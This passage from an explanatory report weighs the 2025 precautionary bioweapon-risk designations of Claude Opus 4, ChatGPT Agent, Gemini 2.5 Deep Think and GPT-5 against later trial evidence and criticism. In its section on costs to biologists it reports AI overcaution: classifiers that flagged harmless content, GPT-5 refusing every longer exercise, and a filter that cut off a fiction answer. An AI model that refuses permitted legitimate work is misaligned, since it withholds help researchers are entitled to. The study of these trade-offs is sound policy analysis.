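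Trials of newer models have not yet filled the gap. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small planning trial that compared novices using Beam with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the result was not statistically significant. Because both groups had a capable model, the trial could show only whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did. In November 2026, Reflection's wet-lab trials of more capable models were still at an early stage.

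### What the trial means for the designations

Of the models that developers had designated as a precaution, participants could use Opus 4 throughout the trial and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic also released under ASL-3, became available in the final week. ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were not on the list of models.

The trial compared participants who could switch freely between these models and others, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with participants who had access to none of them. It did not test these models individually, and Claude models together produced only about a quarter of the text that participants received. The result therefore cannot show whether Opus 4 or GPT-5 was above its developer's threshold.

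The trial does support the view that the designations overestimated the danger. Opus 4 had greatly improved novices' written plans, but novices with access to Opus 4 and its main rivals completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than people with a search engine. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, wrote that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had had these results in May 2025, they would have supported clearing Opus 4, at least on the scale the company used for the written-plan trial.

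The trial's results would not have been a conclusive argument against the designations. Anthropic's policy required strong evidence that a model lacked the relevant skills, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. OpenAI has not published a number for its threshold of "meaningful" help to novices, so it is unclear whether a doubling would cross it. The trial makes a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it leaves some of the doubt behind the designations.

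The case for keeping later models under the same protections is stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and users are becoming more experienced. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models' gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

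This argument also has a weakness, because it relies on written tests. In 2025, excellent scores on these tests led experts to expect a large effect in the laboratory, but the trial did not find one. Better scores in 2026 are a good reason to repeat the trial, though they do not show what it would find.

Repeating the trial is expensive but feasible. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it estimates for developing the LAB-Bench questions. Time was the harder problem, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR therefore suggests running such trials about every six months, separately from individual releases, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. It limits this proposal to releases that the developer can change afterwards, which excludes open-weight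 models.

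## How the cases compare, and the objections to acting without proof

The four decisions about biological risk in 2025 led to similar safeguards, but the companies made them for different reasons. The evidence row in the table below is partly inference, because only Google said which evidence was the main reason for its decision.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) |
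|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Threshold | CBRN-3 | High, biological and chemical | CBRN uplift 1 (the model reached its alert threshold) | High, biological and chemical |
| Stated reason | Anthropic could not clearly rule the capability out | Small gains over models already "on the cusp" | Google needed further study to decide | Mainly readiness for more capable updates |
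| Evidence that weighed most | Written-plan trial and expert red-teaming | Slight improvement over earlier models | Estimates by 15 experts | No single result; scores about equal to o3's |
| Main safeguards | Live classifiers, bug bounty, over 100 security controls | Refusal training, two live monitors, account bans | Restricted answers, usage limits, later review of conversations | The same monitors, plus rules for outside developers |
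| Who reviewed it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; shared with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Responsibility and Safety Council | Safety Advisory Group |
| Present status | No published conclusion; ASL-3 continues on later models | Never withdrawn; later models inherit it | Cleared by November 2025 | Never withdrawn; OpenAI treats its successors as High |

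Anthropic's trust is the only reviewer here from outside a company, and Anthropic did not need its approval.

### Three meanings of "precautionary"

Anthropic and Google each had doubts about a model they had already built. Anthropic later wrote that rising test scores meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was unsure whether several minor gains across a series of models had together crossed the threshold. With GPT-5, it was mainly preparing for updates it had not yet released.

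These reasons call for different evidence to end the designation. If a large laboratory trial established that novices with any of these four models did no better than novices with a search engine, Anthropic could lift the protections on Opus 4, and Google would have public evidence to support its clearance of Deep Think.

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI would also want to know how far below the threshold the model was, so that it could measure later gains from that point. The trial would change little for GPT-5. OpenAI could end GPT-5's designation if it tested the updates and found them safely below the threshold, or if it stopped expecting more capable updates.

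Such evidence is hard to get. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers who study AI help with real weapons risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. Trials also take longer than the time between product releases, so when a result arrives, the company is usually selling a newer model and has little reason to pay for clearing the old one.

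Only Google has ended its designation. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company had still not reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. OpenAI has instead extended the High label to more models. In August 2025, it applied the label to GPT-5's reasoning model but not to the fast model that answered most questions. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the company's first Instant model to receive the label, as TokenFeed noted.

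### Whether weak tests can justify a decision

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a sceptical case five months before the first designation. It argued that policy should not rely on assessments that lack sound theory or rigorous methods. It called for research on every stage of making and using a biological weapon, including access to materials, skills and laboratories. It also recommended more attention to models built specifically for biology, and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

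The tests are weak evidence for clearing a model as well as for designating it. Ho and Berg shared many of the sceptics' doubts about the tests but thought the sceptics' standard of proof was "possibly too high", because reliable tests of physical work are so hard to run regularly.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A company that hosts its own model has an easier choice, because it can remove a filter much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. This is a good argument for acting on weak tests, as long as the company later checks whether it still needs the filter.

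### Marketing and favourable regulation

When Claude 4 came out, The Stack, a technology news site, said a cynic might wonder about the "potential marketing utility of such warnings". A model that might help someone make a weapon sounds powerful. The Stack cited Anthropic's statement that its models were far from accelerating computational biology as evidence that the risks remained low. But that statement came from tests for ASL-4, and the designation concerned help to novices.

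In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that Anthropic was engaged in "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. He also blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and he did not mention ASL-3 in the reported remarks.

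Critics made the accusation again in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to about 40 companies because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to Entrepreneur magazine, the critics again included Sacks, along with Perry Metzger, chairman of the policy group Alliance for the Future, who said the hype had "spread like wildfire".

Anthropic's replies to Sacks were mostly about politics. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2025) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had rebutted "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions, and that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, had called it "one of the good guys".

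The companies' actions are a better answer. If OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity, it could have been the first to make such a designation by applying it to o3 in April 2025, since o3's scores were about as good as GPT-5's. Anthropic accepted real burdens under ASL-3 but later described them as reasonable, so the designation may have been a fairly easy way to appear both capable and responsible.

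A company can also benefit from a warning that is justified, as Ho and Berg thought this one largely was.

As an attempt to win favourable regulation, the designation of Opus 4 worked badly, by Anthropic's own later account.

Journalists sometimes made the warnings sound stronger than they were. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach High. Fortune (2025) wrote that some would reach the company's "highest risk tier", although Critical is higher. Lawfare called Opus 4 the first model to "demonstrate a certain level of capability" related to biological weapons, but said in the next sentence that Anthropic could not rule it out. Such coverage gives a company some of the publicity of a dangerous discovery, even if its own statement was careful.

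### The developer as judge of its own case

Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These are the easiest tests for outsiders to interpret, because researchers have usually published example questions.

The companies' best defence is that a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone make a weapon. Ho and Berg accepted this in part, but pointed out that developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. They thought outside testers might deserve more trust, and named the British and American government institutes, SecureBio and RAND. But those testers may not get a model before its release, and companies often find it simpler to run the tests themselves.

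A company's commercial incentives make its high-risk designations easier to trust than its clearances, but they don't make its claims about safeguards easier to trust. About three months after Opus 4 launched, Stein-Perlman compared four developers and thought some companies' protections seemed adequate if they were switched on, but that it was unclear whether they always were. The Next Web later reported that Anthropic's protections were not running on its human-feedback platforms at that time.

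By 2026, outsiders were reviewing some of the companies' conclusions in detail. METR found that Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk from automating research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In biology, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's case for placing the model below the company's upper threshold depended mostly on people's judgements of the model's failures in red-teaming. These reviews let readers see how much evidence supports a conclusion, but neither reviewer could stop a release.

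### Never saying that a threshold was crossed

A company that says only that it "cannot rule out" a capability may never have to admit that its product has that capability. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make companies more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that missing evidence would count in favour of caution.

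*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's upper biological threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, taking the threshold's wording "at face value", Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. But it did not treat the threshold as crossed, apparently because it considered the wording a poor proxy for the actual risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also points out that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer names the tests that would show a crossing, and instead calls for a compelling argument from the developer. Readers therefore cannot tell in advance what result would lead Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

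However, companies have sometimes concluded that a model had reached, or had likely reached, a capability threshold, so a precautionary designation can be a step towards a finding. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the novice-level threshold as "likely crossed", and gentic.news reports that Anthropic concluded the later Mythos 5 had met it. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity.

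None of the four biological designations of 2025 has ended that way. Settling the question may not change a company's safeguards, but it would help outsiders judge whether the tests had been too sensitive. A deadline for publishing a conclusion, even an inconclusive one, would make it harder to use the label to avoid the question permanently.

### The cost to legitimate biologists

OpenAI acknowledged that its biology policy for ChatGPT Agent "currently errs on the side of being conservative" and thought the agent was more likely to refuse harmless questions than to give dangerous answers.

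The published figures measure the cost only indirectly:

- About a quarter of what OpenAI's first classifier identified as biology was about something else. This did not block anything, but sent the content to the second monitor.
- In a set of hard examples, about 35 percent of what the second monitor flagged was harmless. OpenAI did not publish the mix of examples. If half of them were dangerous, the monitor flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.
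- Deep Think's 9.9 percent drop on Google's instruction-following test may have had causes other than the CBRN safeguards.

In OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5, the released model rarely refused knowledge questions but refused all the longer exercises, some of which resembled ordinary research. The safeguards may therefore have hindered biologists who wanted help with a whole task much more than those who had a quick question.

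None of these figures gives the share of legitimate biologists' requests that the companies blocked. Anecdotes suggest the filters could misfire well outside biology too. One reader of Stein-Perlman's comparison said Claude Opus had cut off an answer about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because it mentioned "biological monitoring".

The companies' main reply is that they can exempt scientists they have vetted, as Anthropic did from the start with Opus 4. Anthropic's filters were also fairly narrow in 2025. According to WDBO, the company later said it had aimed them mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. The objection applies more strongly to the broader filters of 2026.

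The burden of chatbot safeguards looks uneven because specialised biology software rarely has any. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had safeguards. A chatbot may refuse a biologist who can freely download a more specialised tool. Filters on chatbots can still hinder novices, because the specialised tools have traditionally required more expertise. But developers are now adding chat interfaces that make the tools easier to use.

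### Whether the designations came too late

Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had never shown that their previous models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro) were safe. Official assessments gave him some support. In January 2025, four months before Anthropic released Opus 4, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that progress on tests was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models".

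In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues show how capable models had become by citing a study in which o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. OpenAI had placed o3 below High. Ho and Berg thought o4-mini, also below High, was broadly as capable as Opus 4, although nobody had published results for o4-mini on Anthropic's written-plan trial.

The companies could reply that they needed time to build safeguards, which explains the timing but does not fully justify it. If OpenAI had designated o3 in April, it might have had to delay the launch until its safeguards were adequate. Requiring such delays is one of the main purposes of a threshold.

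In hindsight, the delay probably did little harm, because access to o3 and other leading models gave novices no clear advantage in the Active Site trial. But the companies did not have that result when they released the earlier models, so they had less reason for confidence than we have now.

Stein-Perlman himself thought misuse through a company's own service was a relatively small problem, because companies largely know how to prevent it. He worried more about stolen models and future systems that act against their developers' wishes. He thought the companies' 2025 record mattered mostly as evidence of how they would handle harder problems later.

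### Official assessments and government action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) is the most prominent official description of precautionary designations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report lists the designations among the main developments of the past year. It describes the uncertainty accurately, stating that companies added safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that models could meaningfully help novices.

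They do not distinguish the reasons for the decisions, though. They present ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 together as precautionary choices made without definitive evidence, and leave out OpenAI's statement that it had designated GPT-5 mainly to be ready for updates. A reader of their account alone would probably think that all three companies had the same doubt about every model.

They also overstate the evidence in one place. They report "substantial assistance" in a "real-world uplift study" and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, but the participants in that study wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Elsewhere they are more cautious, noting that larger studies are needed, that chemical risks have received less testing than biological ones, and that experts still disagree about whether models mainly help novices or people already trained.

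The report has some ties to other participants in this debate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, and Anson Ho, who co-wrote the Epoch AI analysis, was in the writing group. The writers had full control of the text. They make no policy recommendations, so they neither endorse nor criticise the designations.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, an interim update from the same project, reported that twelve companies had published safety frameworks in 2025 but that their commitments were "difficult to verify externally". Lawfare treated Opus 4's designation as an early sign that widely available models would have similar abilities, since rivals had previously caught up with leading models and released their own models for anyone to download.

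There is no clear evidence that any government changed a rule or programme because of the designations. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when Anthropic released Opus 4, as Perrigo noted. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions were turning some safety practices into legal duties, but they did not attribute this to the designations. The British and American institutes that tested ChatGPT Agent's safeguards already existed.

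In July 2026, fourteen months after the first designation, Google DeepMind was still asking for a more systematic approach. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would answer to the US government, Axios reported. Owen Larter, the company's policy director for frontier AI, hoped that a process under a presidential executive order would produce a "durable framework" for testing models before release.
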